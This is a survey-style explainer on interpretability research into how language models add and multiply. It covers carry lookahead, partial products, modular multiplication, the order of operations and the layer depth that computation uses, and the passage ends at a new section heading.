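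Llama 3 8B writes three digits per token, so it has to produce all three digits of a sum such as 402 at once. Longer answers are also difficult because the first token can depend on a carry from digits the model has not yet written. In 111,382 + 111,634 = 223,016, the tens digits produce a carry. The hundreds digits add to 9, so that carry continues into the first token of the answer, 223. Accuracy on the last digit of that token fell sharply for such sums.

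#### A carry by degrees

Wen and colleagues propose a graded version of lookahead for Qwen3-4B. In their account, the model estimates a "carry potential", the value of everything to the right of the current column, measured in units of that column. For the hundreds digit of a three-digit sum,

$$\Phi = \frac{\text{sum of the tens digits}}{10} + \frac{\text{sum of the ones digits}}{100}.$$

The correct carry is $\Phi$ rounded down. For 147 + 293, $\Phi$ is 1.40, well above 1. For 147 + 255 it is 1.02, and for 256 + 142 it is 0.98. In these last two cases, a small error in the estimate can produce the wrong carry.

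When Qwen added three ten-digit numbers, its errors did cluster near whole values of $\Phi$. Random noise with a standard deviation of about 0.05 fitted the pattern with an $R^2$ of 0.80. With that much noise, the model would get the carry wrong about 34% of the time in sums like 147 + 255 but 2% in 140 + 250, where $\Phi$ is 0.90. A model that looked ahead only one column would have to guess in both cases. The graded account could therefore explain why Mistral and Gemma do better than guessing would, although nobody seems to have tested it on those models.

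A linear probe can calculate $\Phi$ from separately stored digits, so reading $\Phi$ from a vector proves little. Wen and colleagues provided more convincing evidence by shifting vectors in the last layer along the direction from one carry value to the next, which changed the digit the model predicted. Vectors near a threshold needed a smaller shift. This shows how an uncertain carry affects the output, but not which earlier layers estimate the carry.

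#### Small models that carry correctly

Transformers trained only on arithmetic can learn the full carrying procedure. Quirke and Barez (2024), in *Understanding Addition in Transformers*, studied a one-layer model that handles the digits in parallel and fails on rare sums in which a carry passes through a run of 9s. Quirke, Neo and Barez (2025), in *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers*, then trained small models that reached 99.999% accuracy. These models classify each column by whether it produces a carry, blocks one or passes one on, which is the same associative scheme that lets a model combine carries in a tree. They can therefore determine the leading digit before writing any of the answer.

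In 147 + 255, the ones column produces a carry and the tens column passes it on, so the hundreds digit is 4. A transformer can learn to look more than one column ahead, so the limit in Mistral and Gemma must come from what they learned. Ordinary text probably does little to train this ability, since only about 10% of random sums require looking more than one column ahead to find the leading digit.

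### Longer sums

Carries also account for many errors in larger models. *AI-rithmetic* (Bie, Dick and colleagues, 2026) tested leading models from 2025 on adding pairs of numbers with up to 100 digits. Most of Claude Opus 4.1's errors came at "close carries", columns that add up to exactly 9 or 10, including any carry they receive, where the model wrongly carried or failed to carry. These errors looked largely independent. If a model gets each close carry wrong with probability $p$, it gets $n$ of them right with probability $(1-p)^n$. About 19% of the columns in a long random sum are close carries, so a model that gets 1% of them wrong would make at least one such error in about 17% of 100-digit sums.

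Both lookahead accounts predict mistakes at close carries. A strict one-column lookahead should fail only where a column's digits add up to 9 before any carry. The graded account also predicts errors where they add up to 8 and a carry raises the total to 9, or where they add up to 10 without a carry. Bie and colleagues did not separate these cases. Some of the models also reason before answering, so their errors need not come from a single forward pass.

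GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro more often misaligned the numbers, as if one had shifted sideways. GPT-5 was more accurate when the number of digits was a multiple of three, probably because its tokeniser groups digits in threes from the left, which leaves a shorter last token at other lengths.

Fourier features don't solve these problems by themselves. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization* (2026) describes a model whose vectors came to encode remainders better, but whose accuracy still collapsed on longer numbers. Longer numbers are harder both to encode and to add, and the study's probes could not fully separate the two difficulties.

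## What does multiplication add?

When you add two numbers, each column contains one pair of digits, and the carry into it is 0 or 1. Multiplication involves more pairs and larger carries. Here is 47 × 86 = 4042, worked column by column:

| Column | Products of digits | Carry in | Total | Digit written | Carry out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ones | 7 × 6 = 42 | 0 | 42 | 2 | 4 |
| Tens | 4 × 6 + 7 × 8 = 80 | 4 | 84 | 4 | 8 |
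| Hundreds | 4 × 8 = 32 | 8 | 40 | 0 | 4 |
| Thousands | none | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 |

The four products of single digits are the partial products. In general, let $a_i$ and $b_j$ be the digits of the two numbers, counted from the right and starting at 0. The total for column $k$ is the carry from the column to its right plus every partial product with $i+j=k$:

$$t_k = r_{k-1} + \sum_{i+j=k} a_i b_j .$$

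The last digit of $t_k$ goes into the answer, and the rest becomes the carry $r_k$.

In 47 × 86 = 4042, the tens digit depends on all four digits of the operands, because its column adds 4 × 6 and 7 × 8 to the carry from 7 × 6. Changing only the 6 to a 5 gives 3995, in which every digit is different. In a product of two four-digit numbers, the thousands digit depends on all eight digits through ten of the 16 partial products, and the carry out of its column can be as large as 35. A model has to collect these digits from many positions and pair them correctly before it can add anything.

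GPT-4 got all of its five-digit additions right but only 5% of its five-digit multiplications in tests reported in *Explaining and Tuning Transformer-based LLMs in Arithmetic Tasks with Human Strategies* (Qiu, Li and colleagues, 2026). Commutativity and associativity can't explain the gap, because both operations obey both laws. The theoretical limit on fixed-depth transformers doesn't explain it either, since long multiplication is in TC0. Some newer models, such as GPT-5.5, get nearly all four-digit products right without writing any steps, but most of what researchers know about how models multiply comes from much smaller ones.

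### Learning to pair the digits

In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers to multiply four-digit numbers directly. They wrote all numbers from right to left, so that the model could work out each carry before the digit that needs it. A two-layer model trained on problems and answers alone got fewer than 1% of products right, and a 12-layer model did no better. About 81% of the individual digits were correct. The two-layer model learned the two rightmost digits and the leftmost one first, then the hundreds digit, but never the four in between.

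The same two-layer design reached 100% accuracy when Bai and colleagues trained it with implicit chain of thought. Their training examples at first included written working, and they removed a little more of it at each stage until only the problem and the answer remained.

Changing one operand digit at a time and measuring the effect on the score of each answer digit showed which operand digits each model used. In the successful model, the middle digits of the answer responded to the operand digits they depend on, while in the failed model they did not respond to some of them. A linear probe for the column total $t_k$ was also much more accurate in the successful model.

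The successful model collects the digits in two stages. To write the hundreds digit, it needs $a_2b_0$, $a_1b_1$ and $a_0b_2$, plus the carry. First-layer heads at earlier positions have already read the digit pairs for these products. At the position of $b_2$, for example, one head reads $a_1$ and $b_1$, and another reads $a_0$ and $b_2$. Second-layer heads then read from the positions where the pairs are stored.

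Bai and colleagues describe this as storing partial products, but attention patterns don't show whether a position holds a product or just two digits. A head that attends to two digits outputs a weighted sum of their vectors, so an MLP has to multiply them. This most likely happens in the first layer, because the second-layer heads average over several positions, and averaging separate digits would lose the information about which ones were paired.

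In the successful model's last layer, the ten digits form a pentagonal prism, with the even digits at the corners of one pentagon and the odd digits at the corners of the other. Digits that differ by 5, such as 2 and 7, are at matching corners. This is a form of Fourier features, since a digit's corner gives its remainder after division by 5 and its pentagon gives its parity. Six periodic terms explained 99% of the variance across the ten digits, whereas six terms would explain about 56% in random numbers.

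Bai and colleagues saw no such pattern in the model trained only on problems and answers. But they looked at the vectors for the hundreds digit, which that model also eventually learned, so a model can apparently get a digit right without the prism.

They conclude that ordinary training gets stuck in a solution that lacks the necessary long-range connections. To test this, they trained a two-layer model without written working but added a second target, making the column total $t_k$ linearly readable from two second-layer heads. Accuracy rose to 99%, so two layers are enough, and the problem is that ordinary training doesn't find the solution. However, the column total is an intermediate result, so the added target may have helped by teaching the model what to calculate as well as by pushing it to connect distant digits.

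In *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication*, Wei (2026) argues that the long-range connections come from writing numbers in a line, not from multiplication. Wei arranged the partial products of two binary numbers in a grid and trained a network with 321 parameters to update each cell from its neighbours. After training on numbers of 2 to 6 bits, the network got every tested product right, up to 4,096 bits.

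This shows that adding the partial products and carrying can be done entirely locally. But Wei's grid contains all the partial products from the start, so the network never has to pair the digits. Pairing them is a large part of what a transformer has to do when it reads "47 × 86". The network also takes slightly more steps than there are bits, whereas a transformer has a fixed number of layers.

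### A space for each carry

*Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (Satariyan, Cousin and Biau, 2026) found that ordinary training can succeed if spaces separate the digits. A six-layer transformer was trained on a million products of four-digit numbers, written from left to right as usual and without intermediate steps. Without spaces, the model got 1% of products right. With a space token between digits, three runs got 89%, 80% and 78%. Only one run was done without spaces, but the difference is very large.

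A transformer predicts each token from the position before it. Without spaces between digits, the vector at one digit has to represent that digit and predict the next one. Spaces may help because the vector at a space has no digit to represent. They also nearly double the number of positions where the model can store partial results, which could explain the benefit too. Satariyan and colleagues have not yet separated these explanations.

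The model learned the outermost digits of the answer first and the two middle digits last. Bai and colleagues' models learned in a similar order, although those models wrote the digits in the opposite direction.

The space before a digit holds the carry into that digit's column. For the thousands digit, the vectors at this space form a ring after the fourth layer, arranged in order of the incoming carry, which ranges from 0 to 30. After the sixth and last layer, they are grouped by the digit the model is about to write. (Commas play a similar role when Qwen2.5 counts the items in a list.)

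To test whether the model uses this information, Satariyan and colleagues took problems where the carry into the thousands column was 10 and patched in the vector at this space from a problem where it was 5. They chose pairs whose partial products in that column had equal or nearly equal sums, so that the carry was the main difference. Patching after the third layer changed the digit to the one implied by a carry of 5 in 46% of cases, compared with 67% after the fourth and 84% after the fifth. Patching any other position after those layers had almost no effect.

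The model therefore uses something at this space that depends on the carry. It could be the carry itself or the column total $t_k$, because matching the sums of partial products makes the two indistinguishable. Finding the carry there also doesn't show where the model computed it. For the ten-thousands digit, patching first had an effect at the space before the hundred-thousands digit, which the model writes earlier and which depends on the same carry. Patching had an effect at the space before the ten-thousands digit only later, so the model seems to pass the carry from one space to the next.

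### Errors in pretrained models

Wen and colleagues' noisy-carry account of long addition predicts errors where the carry potential is close to a whole number. For the hundreds digit of 47 × 86, the carry potential is 80/10 + 42/100 = 8.42, and the carry is 8.

Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026), in *Close enough?*, tested this account on multiplication. They gave five small models 16,991 multiplication problems with no room for written steps. The set included every problem with one- or two-digit numbers and random samples of larger problems, up to three digits by four.

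The noisy-carry account did not fit Qwen3.5-2B's errors on two-digit products. The errors did not cluster near whole numbers, and the best version of the account had an $R^2$ of −1.74, which is worse than predicting the same error rate everywhere. Bolton and colleagues suggest that errors in forming the partial products and errors in adding them are too entangled to produce a clean pattern. The carries are also much larger than in addition, and the noise might grow with them, which a fit with one fixed noise level would miss.

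When Qwen3.5-2B got the tens digit wrong, the wrong digit had the right parity in 92.7% of 3,542 errors, compared with about 44% expected by chance. If the correct answer was 4042, for example, the model was more likely to answer 4022 or 4062 than 4032. The effect was weaker in the other Qwen models and absent in Llama and Gemma.

| Model | Products right | Tens-digit errors with the right parity |
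|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 60.8% | 69.5% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 56.4% | 92.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 50.4% | 67.9% |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 28.8% | 44.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 25.0% | 45.2% |

Bolton and colleagues suggest that the Qwen models track a digit's parity more reliably than its exact value, as a model with Fourier features might. The models may instead be computing the answer's remainder after division by 4. If the last digit is right, the parity of the tens digit is right exactly when this remainder is right. For example, 4042, 4022 and 4062 all leave a remainder of 2, while 4032 leaves 0. The remainder of a product depends only on the remainders of its operands, so a model could get the parity right with a table of 16 cases, without working out the tens column. Testing either idea would require looking inside the models, which Bolton and colleagues have not yet done.

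For the largest products, the leading digits of Qwen3.5-2B's answers showed a different pattern, with 64% of the wrong digits in the ten-thousands column and 85% in the hundred-thousands column off by one. Noisy carries could explain these errors, but the sample is small. The model trained by Satariyan and colleagues also made mostly off-by-one errors, but in the middle of the answer, so Qwen3.5-2B probably doesn't get its lower digits from the kind of carry they found.

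### Multiplying without digits

In multiplication modulo $n$, each number from 0 to $n-1$ is a single token, so the problem involves no separate digits, partial products or carries.

If $n$ is prime, every nonzero number is a power of some fixed base. Modulo 7, one such base is 3:

| Exponent | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power of 3, modulo 7 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 5 |

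To multiply two nonzero numbers modulo 7, you can write them as powers of 3 and add the exponents. For example, 2 × 6 = 3² × 3³ = 3⁵ = 5, because 12 leaves a remainder of 5 when divided by 7. The powers repeat every six steps, since 3⁶ = 1. A model can therefore multiply by rotating around a circle with the numbers in the order 1, 3, 2, 6, 4, 5, just as it can add by rotating around a circle with the numbers in their usual order.

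Furuta, Minegishi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers*, found that models trained on modular addition used only a few periods, while those trained on multiplication seemed to use all of them equally. They missed a pattern that appears when the numbers are sorted by their exponents. Nguyen (2026), in *The Discrete-Log Clock*, sorted them this way before looking for periods in a one-layer transformer trained on products modulo 113. Only four periods stood out, and 496 of the 512 MLP neurons each followed mainly one of them. No neuron did so when the numbers were in their usual order.

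Nguyen's evidence comes from the structure of the model's weights and activity, not from interventions. But it fits with the earlier study, in which Furuta and colleagues found that a transformer trained on one of the two operations could help with learning the other, although the vectors for the numbers did not transfer. We would expect this if both operations use rotation and differ mainly in how they arrange the numbers. The two operations can't match exactly, because exponents add modulo 112 when the numbers multiply modulo 113.

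Nguyen's model got every product right after training on 30% of them. A one-layer transformer can therefore learn multiplication modulo a prime when each number is a single token, so much of the difficulty of long multiplication probably comes from having to work digit by digit.

#### When some numbers have no inverse

The exponent method fails when $n$ is not prime. Finding the last digit of a product, for example, is multiplication modulo 10. Multiplying by 3 undoes multiplying by 7, because 7 × 3 = 21 ends in 1. But no number undoes multiplying by 6. Both 6 × 2 and 6 × 7 end in 2, so you can't recover the other factor from the last digit.

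However, the method works within groups of numbers that share the same factors with 10. One such group is 2, 4, 6 and 8. Multiplying any of these by 6 leaves its last digit unchanged, so 6 acts as 1 does in ordinary multiplication. 2 and 8 are inverses because 2 × 8 ends in 6.

Chen, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *Multiplication Beyond Groups*, propose that transformers use these groups. They trained a one-layer model on products modulo 165, which is 3 × 5 × 11 and gives eight groups. In their account, the model first identifies the answer's group, then finds the answer within it using periodic features and local inverses.

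The vectors for numbers in the same group did lie in a small subspace. One attention head's pattern followed the boundaries between groups, while the other three varied within them. Features based on local inverses explained 99.4% of the variance in the model's answer scores for a group of two numbers, but only 71.2% for the largest group, which has 80. Chen and colleagues stress that all of this evidence is correlational. They also studied only moduli without a repeated prime factor. For other moduli, such as 12, some groups have no number that leaves the others unchanged under multiplication, as 1 does.

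### Does a pretrained model multiply where it adds?

In Llama 3 8B, multiplication seems to work in broadly the same way as addition but to use more components. Nikankin and colleagues found that every operation uses three particular attention heads, one for the operator and one for each operand, to copy information to the last position. Six heads were enough to preserve 97% of the model's performance on addition. Multiplication needed 20 heads to preserve 90%, including four of the six used for addition.

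The important MLP neurons overlap too. On average across pairs of operations, 54% of the neurons important for either operation were important for both. This means that about 70% of the neurons important for one operation were also important for the other, compared with about 1.5% if the two sets were chosen at random. Nikankin and colleagues nevertheless call the overlap relatively low and treat each operation as a separate circuit. The average covers all four operations, so the overlap between addition and multiplication could be somewhat higher or lower.

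Evidence about which layers handle multiplication is weaker. Naganna and colleagues fitted a single linear probe to answers from all four operations, and its accuracy first passed 50% at layer 19. Since the probe pools the operations, multiplication could become readable earlier or later than addition. Copying the activity of neurons shared by symbols, word problems and code corrected 80% to 85% of the failures in multiplication, compared with over 97% in addition and subtraction.

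The models may also represent numbers somewhat differently when they multiply. In GPT-J, the helix that Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted had 86% of the effect of the model's own vector in addition, but only 66% in multiplication by 1.5.

These studies used problems whose answers fit in a single token. That left Naganna and colleagues with 2,520 possible multiplication problems, few enough for a model to have memorised many of them. Nobody appears to have looked for partial products or carries inside a pretrained model that reliably gets four-digit products right, although Qwen3.5-397B is one such model and researchers can examine its internal vectors.

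## Are chains of operations done in order?

Someone who works out 23 + 48 + 15 from left to right gets 71 and then 86. A language model that answers directly might do the same. Attention gives the model access to the 23 at the position of the 48, so it could compute 71 there in its early layers and add the 15 later. Or it could combine all three numbers only at the "=", after attention has brought them there. Because addition is commutative and associative, it might then never compute 71.

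### Three numbers meet at the last token

In *All for One*, Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues (2025) tested the first possibility by preventing the model from working that way. They intervened on Llama 3 8B in two ways as it added and subtracted numbers from 0 to 100, each of which is a single token.

One intervention removes the information a position holds about the other numbers. At the 48, it replaces the vector after a chosen layer with its average over many sums of the form "x + 48 + y". The average still encodes a 48 in the middle of a three-number sum, but nothing about the 23. At the "=", the average encodes no particular numbers. Mamidanna and colleagues could do this after the first 15 of the model's 32 layers with almost no loss of accuracy, but accuracy collapsed when they did it one layer later.

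The other intervention restricts attention in the remaining layers. Each position can attend only to itself and the marker that opens the text, except that the "=" can also attend to all the other positions for a few layers. Two such layers, the 16th and 17th, were enough. In the last 15 layers, the "=" can attend only to itself and the opening marker.

The table gives each model's normal accuracy and its faithfulness, the paper's term for the share of the model's correct answers that stay correct when both restrictions apply.

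| Problem | Llama 3 8B, accuracy | Llama 3 8B, faithfulness | Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy | Llama 3.1 8B, faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A + B + C | 99.4% | 99.5% | 99.8% | 99.5% |
| A + B − C | 93.2% | 94.4% | 95.6% | 97.4% |
| A − B − C | 74.8% | 99.5% | 95.6% | 98.3% |
| A − B + C | 29.6% | 31.2% | 97.7% | 96.7% |
| A + B | 96.2% | 85.4% | 95.3% | 77.1% |
| A × B | 93.7% | 71.0% | 73.7% | 50.3% |

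The restricted model can't hold 71 at the position of the 48, yet it gets nearly all the three-number sums right. So these problems don't require computing A + B early, at B's position, though the full model might still do so redundantly.

The attention heads make it less likely that the model computes A + B first. The two transfer layers have 64 heads in total, and accuracy on A + B + C stayed at 95.5% after Mamidanna and colleagues removed 59 of them. Of the five that remained, one attended to A, one to B and one to C. The same five heads mattered most in the unrestricted model, where there would be little need for a head that fetches A if the sum A + B were already stored at B. The head for A is also one layer later than those for B and C. If the model adds numbers as soon as they arrive, it may well start with B + C.

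The weak case is A − B + C, where Llama 3 8B gets only 29.6% of problems right. Under the restrictions, it still gets fewer than a third of those right. Mamidanna and colleagues suggest that the model has no consistent method for these problems. Llama 3.1 8B does well on the same expression with and without the restrictions, so the expression itself isn't the obstacle. Tallying Llama 3's wrong answers would show whether it often computes A − (B + C) instead.

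Oddly, faithfulness is lower for A + B than for A + B + C, probably because of the format. The two-number problems had no spaces, and faithfulness rose to 100% when the prompt was "The sum of A and B is". Products may need a longer transfer, which would fit with Nikankin and colleagues finding more heads for multiplication.

Two layers of transfer are not enough for every kind of addition. Faithfulness fell to 0.5% when the sum was written as a word problem about how many cookies John and Jane have together, and to 0.1% when it was written as a short Python program. The full model solved nearly all of these. Tokens in such prompts have to exchange information earlier, perhaps to establish what to add. Even plain sums require some early attention. When Mamidanna and colleagues let each token in the first 15 layers attend only to itself and the opening marker, instead of substituting averages,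 the model got nothing right. The averages preserve the general form of the problem, which the early layers seem to depend on.

#### Running totals at the plus signs

*States Hidden in Hidden States* reaches the opposite conclusion about longer sums. The study, which concentrated on Qwen-72B, used a small neural network to identify the running total at each operator from ten candidates. The network was right 100% of the time at the second plus sign, where the total covers two numbers. Its accuracy was 99%, 74% and 62% at the next three plus signs, and 37% at the "=". The study interprets this as a running total that the model passes along the sum, with less precision at each step.

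A network with a hidden layer can add numbers itself, even more easily than a linear probe can. The declining accuracy may only mean that six numbers are harder for it to add than two. The disagreement could also reflect a real difference between models, because Mamidanna and colleagues did not test any Qwen model. Their method requires each number to be one token, and Qwen splits numbers into single digits.

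Work on longer numbers offers a little support for the idea that models add all the numbers at once. Wen and colleagues found that when Qwen3-4B adds three ten-digit numbers, its last-layer vectors are arranged by the column total of all three digits and by a single carry of 0, 1 or 2. Adding two of the numbers first and then the third would produce two separate carries of at most 1 each, but the model could have merged them by the last layer.

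### Order within the last position

Once the "=" has received the three numbers, Llama 3 8B has 15 layers left to combine them. It could still compute A + B in one MLP and add C in a later one. The restrictions in *All for One* don't test this, because they leave the MLPs intact.

Expressions that mix operations are a better test, because they can't be regrouped freely. In 2 + 3 × 3, the model has to compute 9 before it can get 11, unless it has memorised the answer or uses a method that avoids the product. Yugeswardeenoo, Nukala and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting the Latent Structure of Operator Precedence in Language Models*, gave such problems to Llama 3.2 3B, using operands from 1 to 9. The model got 4,401 of 8,547 right. In 63.6% of the problems it got right, the logit lens ranked the intermediate result first at some point between layers 16 and 27, always after an MLP.

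Some of these matches are uninformative because the intermediate result is also the answer, as in (4 + 3) × 1, or an operand, as in 2 + 3 × 1. With numbers this small, an intermediate result will also sometimes rank first by chance, so the figure needs to be compared with how often numbers that play no part in the calculation rank first. The paper's linear probes could read the intermediate result right after the first layer, but this is more likely to reflect arithmetic in the probe than in the model.

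Yugeswardeenoo and colleagues also fitted a probe to the vectors at the operator signs to predict which operation comes first. It was right 100% of the time after the first layer's attention. But a vector can't contain information about later tokens, and the text up to the "*" is the same in "2*3+4", where the multiplication comes first, and "2*(3+4)", where it comes second. A perfect score is possible only if the prompts avoid such pairs or the tokeniser joins the "*" to the bracket, so the probe may have used positions and brackets. In a few examples, swapping selected coordinates between the two operator vectors made the model give the answer for the wrong order of operations. The researchers had picked those coordinates because they raised that answer's score.

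Li, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Memory or Reasoning?*, studied Qwen2.5 14B, which has 48 layers. They copied vectors into an expression made of zeros, such as 0 + (0 − 0), and checked which number the model then produced. The operands appeared at their own positions, while intermediate and final results appeared only at the last position, from about layer 31. So at least one Qwen model also seems to combine the operands at the end.

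For one group of expressions, the intermediate results then became harder to recover as the final result became easier, as we would expect if the model turns the intermediate results into the final one. Li, Huang and colleagues tested this on expressions of the form (a − b) + (c − d). Normally, they could recover the two differences in 47% and 36% of cases and the final result in 81%. When they disrupted the 32 attention heads that contribute most to the MLP at layer 33, where the differences usually appear, these rates fell to 27% and 21% for the differences and 26% for the final result. When they disrupted the heads that contribute most to the MLP at layer 36, where the final result usually appears, the rate for the final result fell to 21%, but the rates for the differences did not fall.

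This pattern fits a calculation in two stages, but the heads that feed layer 33 also carry the operands, so without those heads the model would fail even if it never used the differences. The differences were recoverable in fewer than half of the cases, compared with 81% for the final result, so either the method misses many of them or the model often answers without using them. A more direct test would be to edit one difference in the vector and check whether the answer changes by the same amount.

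### Avoiding the order

A model may learn to take steps in order only if its training data gives it no easier method. Lin, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers is Reasoning through Shortcuts*, trained a 12-layer version of GPT-2 from scratch on chains such as

$$a = 9 + 4,\quad b = a - 6,\quad c = b + 2,\quad c = \,?$$

with all arithmetic modulo 23. The training problems had one to five steps, and the model had to answer directly.

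When the lines always came in the order of calculation, the model learned to follow them. It solved every problem with up to five steps, 99% of those with six and nearly 90% of those with seven. Patching showed that the effect of the first number reached the end of each successive step at a deeper layer.

To check whether the model was carrying intermediate results forward, Lin and colleagues changed the numbers in the first two steps. Patching had strong effects at the later steps when the change altered the second step's result, but the effects faded from the third step on when that result stayed the same. A model that merely collected the numbers would not show this difference, so this is much better evidence of stepwise calculation than a probe could give.

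A model trained on shuffled lines behaved differently. On five-step problems in calculation order, it scored 92% when no step subtracted a variable, 20% when one did and 4% when two did, which is the rate for guessing among 23 answers. Lin and colleagues attribute this to a shortcut based on commutativity. In the chain above, the model can ignore the variables and add the signed numbers in any order, since 9 + 4 − 6 + 2 = 9. If the middle line is $b = 20 - a$, the right answer is still 9, but the shortcut gives 9 + 4 + 20 + 2 = 35.

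The model could still add everything at once when a step subtracts a variable. The subtraction reverses the sign of every number that came before, so the model could compute −9 − 4 + 20 + 2. Flips and rotations of a triangle have the same structure, and a model can handle those without going step by step. But the sign of each number depends on how many later steps subtract a variable, and when the lines are shuffled, the model has to trace the variables to find out which steps are later.

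Four large models from 2024 showed a similar weakness when they had to answer directly. On three-step problems, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from nearly 100% with no subtracted variables to about 30% with two, whatever the order of the lines. It did better than that on nine-step problems without subtracted variables. These results are consistent with the models using the shortcut but don't establish that they do, because problems with subtracted variables may be harder for any method. The shortcut would give a specific wrong answer, such as 35 in the example, so the models' errors could show whether they use it.

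In an informal experiment, a fine-tuned GPT-3.5 could directly add at least 50 numbers, with no apparent limit, but managed only about five operations when additions and multiplications alternated. This may be partly because multiplication is harder than addition and makes the numbers grow faster, but it would be very surprising if the model did 50 additions one after another.

Newer models are much better at calculations with a fixed grouping, as GPT-5.5's near-perfect direct answers to nested operations showed.

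#### Fetching before adding

Some steps can't be merged into one sum. In "b = 17, b + 19 =", the model has to find the value of b before it can add. In *Assign and Add*, Exoo, Bietti and Sous (2026) trained a two-layer transformer on such problems, modulo 59. Each layer has one attention head, and only the second layer has an MLP.

In the first layer, attention copies the "b" before the 17 into the 17's position, so the vector there encodes both the number and its variable. Attention also copies the two operands, "b" and 19, into the "=" position. In the second layer, the "=" position attends to the number labelled "b" and copies the 17 along with the 19. The MLP then adds them. Because the MLP comes after both rounds of attention, fetching always happens before adding.

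The MLP also does the modular addition when the prompt gives both numbers directly. Exoo and colleagues fed it only the sum of the two numbers' vectors, as the second head would deliver them, and it got 99.94% of all pairs right. Probes could predict the answer only after this MLP. Since a linear probe can't do modular addition on separately stored numbers, this is good evidence that the MLP does it.

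Sharing one adder also helps the model generalise. Exoo and colleagues withheld about 30% of number pairs from training in every form, so that if 1 + 3 was missing, so was c + 3 with c = 1. The model was 99.4% accurate on a test set of such cases, and 99.6% accurate when a variable appeared on a side of the plus sign where it had never appeared in training. During training, the model learned to add numbers before it learned to look up variables.

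Llama 3 8B may need something similar for the Python prompts on which the restricted model failed. Those programs assign the numbers to variables and then add the variables, so one brief transfer to the last token may come too late to connect each name with its value.

### Do harder problems use more layers?

If a model carries out dependent steps in successive layers, problems with more steps should involve deeper layers. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, looked for this pattern in the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3 models and did not find it.

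They computed a depth score, the average layer number weighted by how much each layer matters:

$$d = \frac{\sum_\ell \ell\, e_\ell}{\sum_\ell e_\ell},$$

where $e_\ell$ is the effect of skipping layer $\ell$ on what the model computes at later tokens. The score rises if later layers matter more. It did not rise with the difficulty of competition mathematics problems, or with the number of facts that a question required the model to connect. Each level of difficulty had 20 examples.

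Csordás and colleagues conclude that models don't break a problem into parts and combine the results across layers. But the score is poorly suited to direct arithmetic because it counts only effects on later tokens. It misses whatever the model does at the "=" to produce the next token, and Llama seems to do its adding there. Harder mathematics problems also usually have longer written solutions, and each step may be no deeper than a step in an easy problem.

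Another of their experiments tests arithmetic more directly. In a problem with several operations, they replaced the vector at one token and one layer of Llama 3.1 8B with an uninformative average, to find out how deep into the model that token still mattered. All the tokens mattered about equally until the middle of the model, and hardly at all afterwards. If the model used the numbers one by one, the later ones should have mattered until deeper layers than the earlier ones.

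That strongly supports a common transfer around the middle, as in *All for One*, but it doesn't show that the model combines the numbers in a single step. After the transfer, the last position has its own copies, so erasing the originals would have no effect even if the model then worked through the copies in order.

The limits may come from training more than from the architecture. Csordás and colleagues also trained models from scratch on mathematics problems, and in those models later steps used deeper layers, though they examined only four examples this way. The effect was clearer in a transformer that reuses the same layers, and in models that did not have to learn to predict the question. Most examples from a fine-tuned Llama model did not show this effect. In the experiment with transformers trained on the symmetries of a triangle, repeating layers and initially training on the answer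 alone also favoured stepwise work.

A model with more layers also doesn't necessarily compute in more steps. Csordás and colleagues fitted linear maps that predict the vectors of Qwen2.5 14B from those of the 1.5B version. The best matches were between layers at the same relative depth, which suggests that the larger model spreads similar work over more layers.

### How written steps turn depth into length

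To answer ((2 + 3) × 4 − 6) × 5 directly, a model that computes each result has to find 5, 20, 14 and 70 in successive layers. If finding 20 takes most of the layers, too few may remain for the subtraction.

Once the model has written "20", it can use all its layers again to subtract 6. A 32-layer model that writes 49 tokens before a one-token answer runs 50 forward passes, so a chain of dependent steps can pass through as many as 1,600 layers instead of 32. Each step must still fit within a single pass, but the model can do more steps by writing more text.

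A written token can carry far less information than a vector of 4,096 numbers, though. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, it conveys at most 17 bits. That is enough for an intermediate result such as 20. Csordás and colleagues point out that writing a token can even help, because choosing one removes noise from the result. But if the model writes 21 instead of 20, the next step usually starts from the wrong number.

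#### Does the answer exist before the steps?

A model could in principle work out the answer while reading the question and then write steps that don't contribute to it. In *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, Kudo, Aoki and colleagues tested nine models with 3 to 34 billion parameters on problems such as "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3; A = ?". The prompt included worked examples, so the models wrote out the steps and solved nearly all the problems.

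Before Qwen2.5 7B began to write, linear probes could recover B in at most 50.5% of cases and A, which depends on B, in at most 17.9%. Once it was writing, the probes could recover both almost perfectly, each shortly before it appeared in the text. All nine models showed this pattern. Because a linear probe can do some of the adding itself, the 50.5% may overstate how often the model had already computed B.

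Patching led to the same conclusion. Replacing the vectors at the written steps changed Qwen's final answer, while replacing those at the question had little effect. When the model was about to write "B = 5", it relied on the "B = 2 + 3" it had just copied, and hardly at all on the same equation in the question. To write "A = 1 + 5", it relied on the "B = 5". In the other model families, the question weakly influenced the value of B.

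When the question contained an extra equation that the answer didn't require, the probes recovered its value in at most 44% of cases. The models seem to compute each value only when they need it. But the worked examples showed that there would be room to write out the steps, so there was little need to compute anything earlier. A model that can solve the whole problem directly might behave differently, which these probes could test.

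## What happens when layers are removed, reordered or repeated?

Most experiments so far changed a vector, an attention head or a group of neurons. A cruder approach leaves the weights unchanged and alters which layers run, or in what order. This is possible because every layer reads and writes vectors of the same length, so layer 7 can take its input directly from layer 5. The table shows the main options for layers 6 and 7 of a longer stack.

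| Change | Layers run | What it suggests if the model still works |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5, 6, 7, 8 | |
| Deletion of layer 6 | 5, 7, 8 | Later layers can do without what layer 6 adds |
| Swap | 5, 7, 6, 8 | Layers 6 and 7 depend little on each other |
| Parallel running | 5, then 6 and 7 side by side, 8 | Neither layer needs the other's output |
| Repetition | 5, 6, 7, 6, 7, 8 | The two layers can work on their own output |

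### Layers that commute and sums that commute

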